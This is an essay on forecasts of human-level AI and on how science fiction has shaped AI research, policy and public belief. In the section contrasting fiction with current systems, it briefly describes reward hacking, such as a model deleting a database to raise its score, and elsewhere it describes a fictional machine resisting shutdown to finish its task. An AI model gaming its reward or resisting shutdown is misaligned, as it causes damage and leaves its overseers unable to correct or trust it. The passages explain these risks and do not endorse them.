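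The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself. A mistake in that evidence would affect several of them at once. Davidson's model also assumes that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone will happen.

In the last method, the forecasters use the full model to produce many possible futures and discard those that do not match what METR found. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November below 4%. The forecast of February 2027 therefore comes from a small set of futures that the team had recently thought very unlikely. This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the 1.7 is right, but if it is too high, the forecasters have kept extreme futures in place of realistic ones.

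Other estimates are considerably lower. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, and Tadepalli gets only 1.10 to 1.12 from OpenAI's staff survey. The team's own forecast also moves later when restricted to futures in which the speedup was 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth since then.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions. They also tried to find out why their previous model had been so far off, but found no firm answer. That is a reason for caution about the new date, since the November adjustments may not have corrected whatever made the model too slow in August.

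### What language models supposedly cannot do

Other critics reject such extrapolations altogether because they think today's methods lack something essential. Some of their arguments fit the results of 2026 much better than others.

Yann LeCun has long argued that a system that writes one word at a time will drift off course, because each word adds a chance of error. If every step is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time and one of 10,000 steps almost never does. But GPT-6 Astra can finish programming tasks that take people a working week. An agent can evidently recover from mistakes when it can run its program, see that it fails and try again. LeCun's argument still applies to work in which nobody notices an error until much later.

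His other objection is that language models cannot predict the consequences of physical actions. This year's successes have little bearing on it, since most of them involved tasks done on a computer. The objection matters most for definitions of human-level AI that include physical work.

In a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, Gary Marcus said that the improvement from making models larger is only an observed pattern, not a law of nature, and that the pattern was already fading. His evidence included Meta's disappointing Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which he called "just okay". Scores on the Epoch index have continued to rise since then, at about 14 points a year, so progress did not fade as he predicted. But companies were also relying more on reinforcement learning, so the rise doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

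Marcus's point about reliability has held up better. He argues that models often fail on problems unlike those in their training, citing examples such as a picture with five hands when the user asked for three. Individual examples go out of date quickly, but OpenAI's agents still complete fewer than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. Marcus favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with other methods. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this view some support, because Claude worked with Lean, a conventional program, but it is also some evidence against expecting such hybrids to take a long time.

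François Chollet, who created the first ARC test in 2019, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. By that standard, a system that has practised on millions of similar problems can score well without being very intelligent. This year's rise in scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 means it is no longer plausible that AI systems cannot handle novelty at all. But companies may have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. It is also hard to tell from the scores how much training the models needed to reach them, which is central to Chollet's definition.

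Mathematics provides another test of novelty. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Shortening a proof by a factor of about 230 takes more than checking many steps. But a person supplied the original strategy, and a system that can finish a new proof may not be able to decide which problems are worth solving.

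The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses common sense, the vast stock of everyday knowledge that people rarely put into words. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she warned that researchers repeatedly underestimate abilities that come easily to people. Nobody has a good test of common sense as a whole, so her objection is hard to confirm or refute. Wiblin (2026) describes attempts to observe it in practice, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He found that models still struggled with such work, and he counts the difference between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He wrote this in July, before Astra came out, but the new models' failures on METR's judgement tasks suggest that the difference persists.

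In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-level intelligence from data is computationally intractable. They consider a method that receives examples of human behaviour and must produce a program that behaves like people noticeably more often than chance would. Given a standard assumption in computer science, they prove that no practical method can always do this, because the computation required grows too fast as situations become more complex.

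The argument is weakest at the word "always", because the proof has to cover every pattern that behaviour could follow, including patterns with no regularity that a machine could learn. Checking whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once is also intractable in general, yet chip designers routinely use software that does it, because their cases have structure that makes them easier to solve. Human language evidently has such structure too, since models trained on it imitate people far better than chance. The theorem may be correct, but it does not show that the remaining human abilities are out of reach.

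### Learning on the job

Most language models do not keep learning after training. They can read notes about earlier work, but the work does not change the models themselves.

*My AI predictions for 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a model to someone who has to solve a deep problem but can think for only 10 seconds at a time. After each interval, the person writes down one word and forgets everything else about the problem. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a model can use the results of its earlier processing as well as the words it wrote. The week-long tasks show that models can also use notes and files to keep track of a large project. When the post appeared, a member of the *AI 2027* team replied that everyone on the team also expected the crucial milestones to come after 2027, though they have since changed their minds.

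Week-long tasks do not test whether a model could get better at a job over a year, because each task starts from scratch. METR cautions that someone who knows a project well may be many times faster than a new hire, which suggests that this kind of improvement matters. An AI that always worked like a brilliant new hire would still be worth paying for, but it would not match an experienced employee unless the experience could be written down and the model could use it well.

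AI research might remove this obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only on narrow technical goals could discover an efficient way for models to learn during use. Even a fairly narrow automated researcher would then make much broader abilities possible. Nobody can count on such a discovery, but forecasters who treat today's lack of memory as permanent have to assume that it won't happen.

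### From AI research to everything else

An AI could surpass every human AI researcher and still be a poor doctor, negotiator or head teacher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities can improve faster and faster while broad ones improve at their old pace, because AI can speed up its own development without getting better at medicine or diplomacy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might bring solutions to famous mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remains slow.

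The AI Futures Project expects the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that can automate all white-collar work to be short. Suppose one of its members gives the first a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the second a 50% chance, the middle of the team's range. Then in about five out of seven futures where the superhuman researcher arrives by that date, the second would arrive by then too, usually within months of the first. Tadepalli stresses that the METR report is no evidence for this part of the forecast. He finds it plausible that a lack of data will slow the step down, but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

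Some data take time to collect, however clever the researcher is. A company could run a thousand trials of a five-year treatment at once, but it would still wait five years for the results. If the design of a second five-year trial depended on those results, the company would wait ten years in total. More computing power does not shorten the wait, and a simulation helps only if somebody already understands the body well enough to build an accurate one. Data on raising children, reforming a school or keeping an alliance together also take time to collect.

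This objection is stronger against superintelligence than against human-level AI. To match an experienced doctor, a system needs to learn only what doctors already know, much of which is in textbooks, case notes and research papers. It might need results that nobody has yet collected to become far better than the best doctors. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to match people in most office work soon after it automates AI research, but expect superhuman medicine to take many years.

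Two things complicate that distinction. Professionals learn much that they never write down, such as how to tell when a patient is hiding something or a client is about to leave, and a system would have to learn this from recordings or practice. But people learn it without vast amounts of data. A medical student becomes a competent doctor in about a decade, after seeing far fewer cases than a company could collect in a month from a large hospital network. If automated researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as the student, a shortage of data would be a much smaller obstacle, and most of the remaining delay would come from getting access to the records and checking that the system was safe.

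The two views lead to different expectations for the next year or two. If better AI research quickly produces general ability, models that improve at programming and mathematics should also improve at designing useful tests, running a shop and judging arguments, even without specific training for those tasks. If it doesn't, the gap between their performance on the two kinds of work should grow. METR's November tests found a large gap, but they were the first of their kind, so there is no earlier result to show whether it is growing or shrinking.

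## How science fiction entered AI research and policy

AI researchers have taken words, ambitions and pictures of future societies from fiction, but there are few documented cases of a story giving them a technical idea. Fiction writers have borrowed at least as much from researchers. Films have also caught the attention of two American presidents, whose officials then justified their decisions on other grounds.

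### Which way the ideas travelled

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which artificial workers rebel against their makers and destroy them. Scientists adopted the word but not the play's engineering, because Čapek's robots are not machines. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that the robots are biological workers, and that such characters reflect slave labour and racial discrimination.

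Real machines had inspired stories long before that. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) describes how European craftsmen built lifelike automata, including a famous mechanical flute player, from the late 17th to the early 19th century. These machines made it seem that artificial people might soon be possible, which led to new fears of deceit. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a young man falls in love with a woman and goes mad when he discovers she is an automaton.

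HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is also better evidence that researchers' optimism influenced fiction than that fiction made researchers optimistic. The director, Stanley Kubrick, took advice from Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to make neural networks grow by themselves. The year in the title fitted a forecast Minsky had made in 1967.

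Clarke later influenced Minsky in turn. Dillon (2022) reports in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that the space elevator in Clarke's fiction inspired Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying and failing to design a pulley that could haul things into space. The Soviet engineer Yuri Artsutanov had already described a space elevator in 1960, so the idea passed from an engineer to a novelist and then to a researcher.

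Vernor Vinge is harder to place because he was a mathematician and computer scientist as well as a novelist. His novella *True Names* (1981) influenced people working on virtual reality. His 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point at which machines more intelligent than people would make the future unpredictable, drew on Good's argument about self-improving machines. Osawa and colleagues list "singularity" among the technical terms that come from science fiction, but Vinge's essay traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. Vinge made the idea famous as a novelist and essayist, but its main argument came from research.

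Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ends his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" with a discussion of Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. The novel belongs to a series about the Culture, a prosperous society governed largely by benevolent AI systems. Amodei says the Culture's principles resemble his own and uses the novel to illustrate how such values can win. Fiction influenced his picture of a good society, but his predictions about medicine rest on an argument about how much AI could speed up research, not on the novel. He also complains that discussing AI in a "sci-fi" tone makes others take the subject less seriously.

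Other borrowings from science fiction are shallower. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, named itself after Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Companies also pay to influence science fiction. Microsoft commissioned stories based on technology in its laboratories and gave them away as an anthology called *Future Visions*.

### What researchers say they get from fiction

Famous examples are a poor guide to how often fiction influences research, because people remember and retell the striking ones. Dillon warns that claims of direct influence are often apocryphal. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though he is said to have invented it in a story.

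Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. Their paper, *What AI researchers read*, combines the interviews with existing evidence and identifies six areas in which literature plays a role.

| Area | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made one team think about a "cooler interface", though it did not supply their research ideas |
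| Choice of career | Asimov's robot stories made one person want to become an expert in cognitive robotics |
| Belonging to a community | One British AI centre named communal areas after Asimov and Banks, which a researcher took as a signal to read them |
| Explaining their work | Films such as *The Terminator* gave them a starting point, often for saying what AI is not like |
| Thinking about ethics | One cited Andrei Tarkovsky's films on the nature of minds, another *Madame Bovary* |
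| Picturing future societies | They mentioned the Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and the Bloomsbury group's way of life |

AI researchers also draw on other kinds of fiction. One who works on recognising emotions said that Agatha Christie's detective novels had improved her understanding of human behaviour.

This was a pilot study of 20 people from one country, so it cannot show how common any of these influences is. It also relies on people's memories of what shaped them. The roboticist who credits Asimov might have chosen the same career without him, and a child who already liked machines was more likely to pick up his books. Still, none of the six areas involves estimating when a technology will arrive. The closest is picturing future societies, and a researcher can find the Culture attractive without having any opinion about when such a society might exist.

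*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing research. The mentions were more frequent in philosophical papers than in technical ones, and most were neutral or utopian. If researchers' fears came mainly from films about killer robots, more of the mentions would presumably be dystopian. But researchers don't always cite what influenced them, and some may leave out *The Terminator* because it would look unserious.

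Science fiction imagines how a speculative technology would change behaviour and society, and some researchers now want to anticipate those changes with scientific methods. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes this approach and names "prospective validity" as a main difficulty, because what people do in a study today may not match what they will do once the technology exists.

### Four hopes and four fears

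In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes for intelligent machines. Each hope has a matching fear, which arises if people lose control of the machines.

| Hope | Matching fear | How one turns into the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI defeats disease and ageing | Inhumanity: people lose their identity | Someone replaces so much of herself to stay alive that she is no longer the same person |
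| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | The worker whom a machine frees from a dull job also loses his pay and purpose |
| Gratification: AI satisfies every desire | Alienation: people no longer need each other | A perfect artificial companion makes human ones seem too much trouble |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners military power | Uprising: AI enslaves or destroys people | A weapon able to defeat any enemy also defeats the people who built it |

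Only the last fear requires a machine that acts against people. The evidence for or against obsolescence comes from employers and wages, so a person's worry about losing an accounting job does not depend on science fiction, even though many stories share the theme.

The survey mixes fiction with non-fiction, so it can't show which influenced the other. Novelists may have taught commentators to fear an uprising, or both may be repeating much older anxieties about servants, armies and children. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* offers a gendered reading of the four pairs, which are themselves only one of several ways to interpret the stories.

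### What kinds of machine appear in stories

The Royal Society's report drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts between May 2017 and May 2018. It concentrated on the English-speaking West and was not a systematic review. The participants found that stories about AI tend to feature human-like machines and to depict either paradise or catastrophe.

Science fiction favours humanlike robots and frightening futures for practical reasons. Film and television need actors, and audiences easily sympathise with a robot when a person plays it. Writers find perfect worlds dull because nothing goes wrong in them, so frightening futures are easier to sell. Studios also prefer to repeat what has already made money. The report adds that British news organisations often illustrate articles on AI safety with pictures of the Terminator, which may appear even beside a researcher's careful interview.

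One presentation at the workshops used a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public also raised it when the Royal Society discussed machine learning with them. They may have picked up this concern from films, or they may simply care who controls a powerful machine.

Osawa and colleagues chose 115 fictional AI systems from works published between 1912 and 2019, with the help of seven science fiction experts (six critics and a writer). They scored the systems on features such as language, learning, consciousness and human shape, then used a statistical method to group similar ones.

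| Type | Number | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Conscious, talkative and human in shape | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | Conscious and helpful, usually in the form of a vehicle or tool | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked, general in ability and good at learning | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Machine | 18 | Inflexible and unable to talk or learn much | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

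All the infrastructure systems date from 1970 or later, after computers and telecommunications had developed. Here, too, writers seem to have followed technology.

The sample does not represent science fiction in general, because the experts picked works for their influence or originality, and 107 of the 115 systems come from Japan or the United States. According to the Royal Society, Japanese stories more often present AI as a friend or tool and less often as a slave or servant. The paper recommends *Beatless*, a novel by its co-author Satoshi Hase, as a key story for designers of future AI. His involvement is a reason to give that recommendation less weight, but it does not affect the counts.

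Neither study tests whether stories make human-level AI seem closer than it is. Osawa and colleagues recorded 20 facts about each fictional system, including its energy source, but not the year it arrives in the story.

### How the stories differ from current systems

The most obvious difference is the body. In the Japanese-American sample, the most common job for human-type AI is housework. Current language models run in data centres and are much better at mathematics and programming than at manual work.

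Stories also give machines human motives, such as revenge, love or a longing for freedom. A language model may instead misbehave because its developers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, as in reward hacking. But models learn from human writing and can imitate the motives in it. A model without human motives can still be dangerous, since deleting a database to improve its score does as much damage as deleting it out of spite.

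In fiction, consciousness and fluent language usually go together. The human, buddy and infrastructure types of fictional AI all score high on both. Current systems write fluently, but that doesn't show they are conscious, because training on text would make them fluent whether or not they were conscious.

A sudden awakening like Skynet's is a poor description of AI progress so far, because models have mastered some abilities while still lacking others. An intelligence explosion would be much faster than this, but even the people who forecast one describe research accelerating over months. Progress could still seem sudden to the public, because a company may train a model in private and then reveal its abilities all at once.

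Fictional AI is also usually a single character, and the human-type systems in the sample almost never act as a group. Osawa and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made of many simpler ones. But a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and a story about one villain with an off switch does little to help people think about such a group.

The Royal Society also complained that stories dwell on things "decades if not centuries away". In 2018 this was close to researchers' own view, but the date they give in surveys for human-level AI has since moved about two decades closer. Critics who make this complaint therefore have to recheck it as forecasts change, unlike the objections to metal bodies and human motives, which do not depend on a date.

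Fiction may also distract people from duller problems. The report mentions biased decisions, privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into gripping stories. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, analysed almost 100 recent works alongside interviews with technologists and writers, because they saw a gap between stories about killer robots and the policy questions that AI is likely to raise soon.

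### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the US air defence command's computer from his bedroom and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. At a meeting a few days later, he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think", according to the New York Times account quoted in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016).

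On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), does not mention the film. The reasons it gives are that foreign nations were already exploiting telecommunications and computer systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. It also continues work under a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications.

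A CIA file containing an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), shows that a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite the 1977 policy. The group first met on 29 August 1983, about 12 weeks after the screening. According to a covering note, including computer systems significantly changed the policy's scope. The timing fits the claim that Reagan's question led officials to add computers, but doesn't prove it. That summer the FBI had also identified the 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere, so officials had real break-ins to consider as well as the fictional one.

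Congress was moving in the same direction. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from the congressional audit office, found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee. The subcommittee's support was not wholly independent of *WarGames*, though, since its chairman had shown a clip from the film at a hearing in 1983.

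Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey gave the job of answering Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), who became the main author of the directive. It put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computer networks, including private ones. The film may have prompted Reagan's question, but it offered no reason to give the NSA this role. Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving it to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and Congress passed his law overriding the directive.

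The film is also about a computer that cannot tell a war game from a war. Reagan's directive is good evidence that a film can draw a president's attention to a neglected risk, but it dealt only with break-ins, not with intelligent machines.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The Biden case involves AI more directly, but the evidence of the film's influence is weaker. In October 2023 the Associated Press reported that Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The report appeared as Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

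Reed's remark is a lighthearted one from a single official, and its wording allows that Biden was already worried. The timing supports that reading, since Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, which are real products of AI. The order justified its measures by citing fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, all of which can be defended as grounds without reference to the film.

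The fact that each president had watched a film is not a reason to reject the policy that followed. Reagan asked whether the film's story could happen, and someone who knew the systems told him it could. If the answer had been no, the film would have been a poor reason to act.

Through Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fiction supplied the content of rules as well as the interest in making them. The first law forbids a robot to harm a person, the second requires it to obey, and the third requires it to protect itself. Osawa and colleagues report that robot charters at Chiba University and in South Korea refer to the laws, and the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* mentions a 100-page US Navy report that does too. Kanta Dihal, one of the researchers behind the four hopes and fears, calls the laws "a storytelling device". Most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about behaviour that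 no one could have predicted from the laws alone, so the stories themselves give a reason not to rely on the laws.

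## Whether fiction changes what people believe about AI

Researchers have found little sign that films make the general public more afraid of AI, and they have hardly studied whether films make human-level AI seem closer. Most studies measure how much people like or fear a technology, but people can fear killer robots without expecting them soon. The public doesn't seem to think human-level AI is close. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) report in *When Will AI Transform Society?* that only 13% of Swedes expected AI to do every job as well as people within 10 years, while 72% thought it never would.

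### Experiments

The best way to find out whether fiction causes a belief is an experiment in which researchers choose at random who sees the fiction.

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. According to their summary for Good Authority, a political science website, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they already had films in mind, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's views.

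Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder of films made a significant difference across the whole sample. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, support for the campaign also did not depend on whether its name included the phrase. In the later survey, however, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Opposition was stronger among those who had answered the film questions first, but only for the keenest viewers.

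With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points. It also tested a reminder of films, not the films themselves. Most Americans already know about the Terminator, so mentioning it may add little to a fear the film gave them years ago. The result for keen viewers is less certain than the overall result, because looking at several subgroups makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance.

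Fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their political trust, though many people had assumed it would. But the experiments were not about AI, and justifying radical action is different from expecting a technology to arrive.

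Two recent experiments came closer to measuring beliefs about what AI can do and when, though neither used fiction. In one, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched videos that presented chatbots as companions, machines or tools. Those who saw the companion video thought chatbots were more capable of thinking and feeling than the other participants did. The machine and tool videos changed people's attitudes but not their beliefs about mental capacities. If a short video can have this effect, a film about a lovable robot probably can too. But the participants judged existing chatbots and did not predict when AI would match people.

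The other experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, did deal with dates. In a March 2024 survey, some people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. They then estimated when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's. Reading any of the dates made people more aware of the risk, but only 2060 made them significantly more worried about losing their jobs. This is surprising, because losing a job in two years is a more urgent problem than losing it in 36. People may have found the early dates hard to believe, or the result may be a fluke. Either way, telling people that such AI was close did not reliably alarm them, even when the text cited experts.

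### What viewing habits can show

Other researchers compare people who know more robot films with people who know fewer. For *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) surveyed 379 older adults with an average age of 66. Those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots, the opposite of what critics of Hollywood would expect.

Participants could name up to three robot films. According to Penn State, 160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. These add up to the full sample of 379, so the survey can't show how anxious people are if they remember no robot films. One of the researchers also said that sympathetic and humanlike film robots "reduce anxiety toward robots", but the survey can't establish cause. People who already like gadgets may watch more robot films and remember them better. People who are relaxed about robots may also remember film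 robots as more sympathetic than nervous people do.

Young and Carpenter's result for keen viewers has the same weakness, because people chose how much science fiction to watch, and those who worry about technology may seek out films about it going wrong. Critics and defenders of Hollywood could each cite a survey, since the keen viewers in that study were more hostile to autonomous weapons, while the people in Sundar's who recalled more films were calmer about robots. Both results could be right, because a weapon that chooses its own targets is more frightening than a machine that helps around the house.

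None of these studies gave people a story about AI and then asked when human-level AI would arrive. To test this convincingly, researchers could show a film about AI to a random half of a large group, then ask everyone what year they expect human-level AI. Ideally, they would ask again a few months later, because an effect that fades in a week would not matter much to policy.

### How a story could change a belief

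One explanation is that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when an example is memorable for another reason, such as a vivid portrayal in a film. Someone who has watched Skynet start a nuclear war in the Terminator films can easily picture a machine uprising, and may mistake that ease for evidence that one is likely.

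*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) provides a rough check. It surveyed 1,078 members of the British public about eight ideas based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Thought it likely | Felt concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% |
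| Computers make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% |
| AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% |

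People generally thought the better-known ideas were more likely, as the availability heuristic predicts. But this could also happen if plausible ideas get more attention. In one clear exception, fewer people had heard about smarter weapons than about computers overpowering humanity, but more thought smarter weapons were likely.

The table also shows why a study of what people fear can't substitute for a study of what they expect. Equal numbers were concerned about machines replacing people and about people preferring AI to human company, but about twice as many thought the first was likely as thought the second was.

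Stories may also lower people's resistance to an idea. A reader absorbed in a character's escape has little attention left for objections, and stopping to raise them would spoil the story. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation". If a report claims that an AI could take over a country's weapons, a careful reader will ask how, but a film can show it happening without explaining how. Transportation would explain why Young and Carpenter found an effect only among keen viewers, although those viewers may have differed from everyone else before they saw any films.

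Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described another mechanism in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when he raised the subject, more than half the time people's first response was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that fictional events are not a sample of what happens in the real world, because an author invents and selects them to make a good story. A person who expects machines to rebel because they did in *The Terminator*, or to obey because Asimov's usually do, is treating a writer's decision as an observation.

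A story can still contain a good argument. If a character explains that a machine would resist being switched off because it could not finish its task once off, readers can assess that reasoning as they would in an essay. But they can't count the machine's resistance in the story as further support.

Few people seem to take films as literally as Yudkowsky feared. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. None was studying science or technology. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, likely or not, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

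The students described bad futures vividly, often by naming a film, but most of them struggled to describe good ones in any detail. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it greatly, and typically put anything resembling the films 100 to 200 years away. Films thus influenced what the students could imagine more than what they expected. Sixty students can't represent the public, though, and the interviewers asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged the students to think of distant dates.

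### Why detail makes a story convincing

Each event added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has 10 independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that the first three all happen is 51%, which falls to 33% for the first five and 11% for all 10.

A story may seem more likely to a reader as it goes on, because each event helps to explain the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this at a conference of forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the break in relations would also happen. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the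 break alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of themselves.

The 11% figure depends on the steps being independent, and in most scenarios they aren't. A company that has automated its programming is more likely to automate the rest of its research. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 50%. A critic who multiplies ten separate estimates without considering how the steps affect one another can therefore make a reasonable scenario look absurd.

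A story can also be unlikely even if its ending is not, because other events could lead to the same ending. Suppose one detailed path to human-level AI by 2035 has an 11% chance, five other paths have an 8% chance each, and no two of the six can happen together. The chance of human-level AI by that date is then at least 51%, even though each path is unlikely.

### *AI 2027* as a story

Gary Marcus has called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, and it does take that form. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain, has Chinese spies steal one of the company's models, and offers two endings.

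Kokotajlo and colleagues chose this form deliberately. They compare the exercise to the war games in which the American military rehearses a conflict over Taiwan. They say that working out the whole sequence helped them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions let people judge later who was right. These are good reasons to write a scenario, but they don't make its events more likely. A general who rehearses an invasion in detail has no more reason to expect one than before, unless he learns something about the enemy's ability to carry it out.

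*AI 2027* is fiction in form, but it also contains forecasts, and calling it fiction does not refute them. The *AI 2027* team later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Nobody could grade *The Terminator* this way, because the film's writers never claimed to be predicting anything.

But the story may persuade readers for the wrong reasons. Someone who remembers the theft vividly may find the dates more convincing, although the theft is not evidence of how fast AI can learn to do research. A useful check is to remove the spies, the politicians and the endings and see what still supports the dates, which is mostly measurements of AI's abilities and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Anyone who rejects the dates because the spies belong in a thriller makes a similar mistake, since the dates could be right even if nobody steals anything.

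### Dismissing a claim because it sounds like a film

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, has described how people dismiss a claim about AI because it resembles a film, without examining the claim. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns in this way. A few of their students reacted to gloomy science fiction by becoming more positive about AI. Many others made film-like futures feel less urgent by placing them in a later century.

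People who campaign on AI risk have faced this problem for years. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". An editor may choose such a picture to attract readers, but it also suggests that the subject is not serious.

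The fact that a claim resembles a story, or came from one, does not settle whether it is true. Writers have imagined so many futures that almost any major technology will resemble one of them. Some caution is reasonable because people repeat exciting ideas more often than dull ones, so hearing a claim frequently is weak evidence that it is true. But this only justifies ignoring the repetition. Someone who gave human-level AI a 20% chance by 2030 before hearing the idea everywhere, and has learned nothing else since, should stay at 20% rather than drop to 2% because there are films about it.

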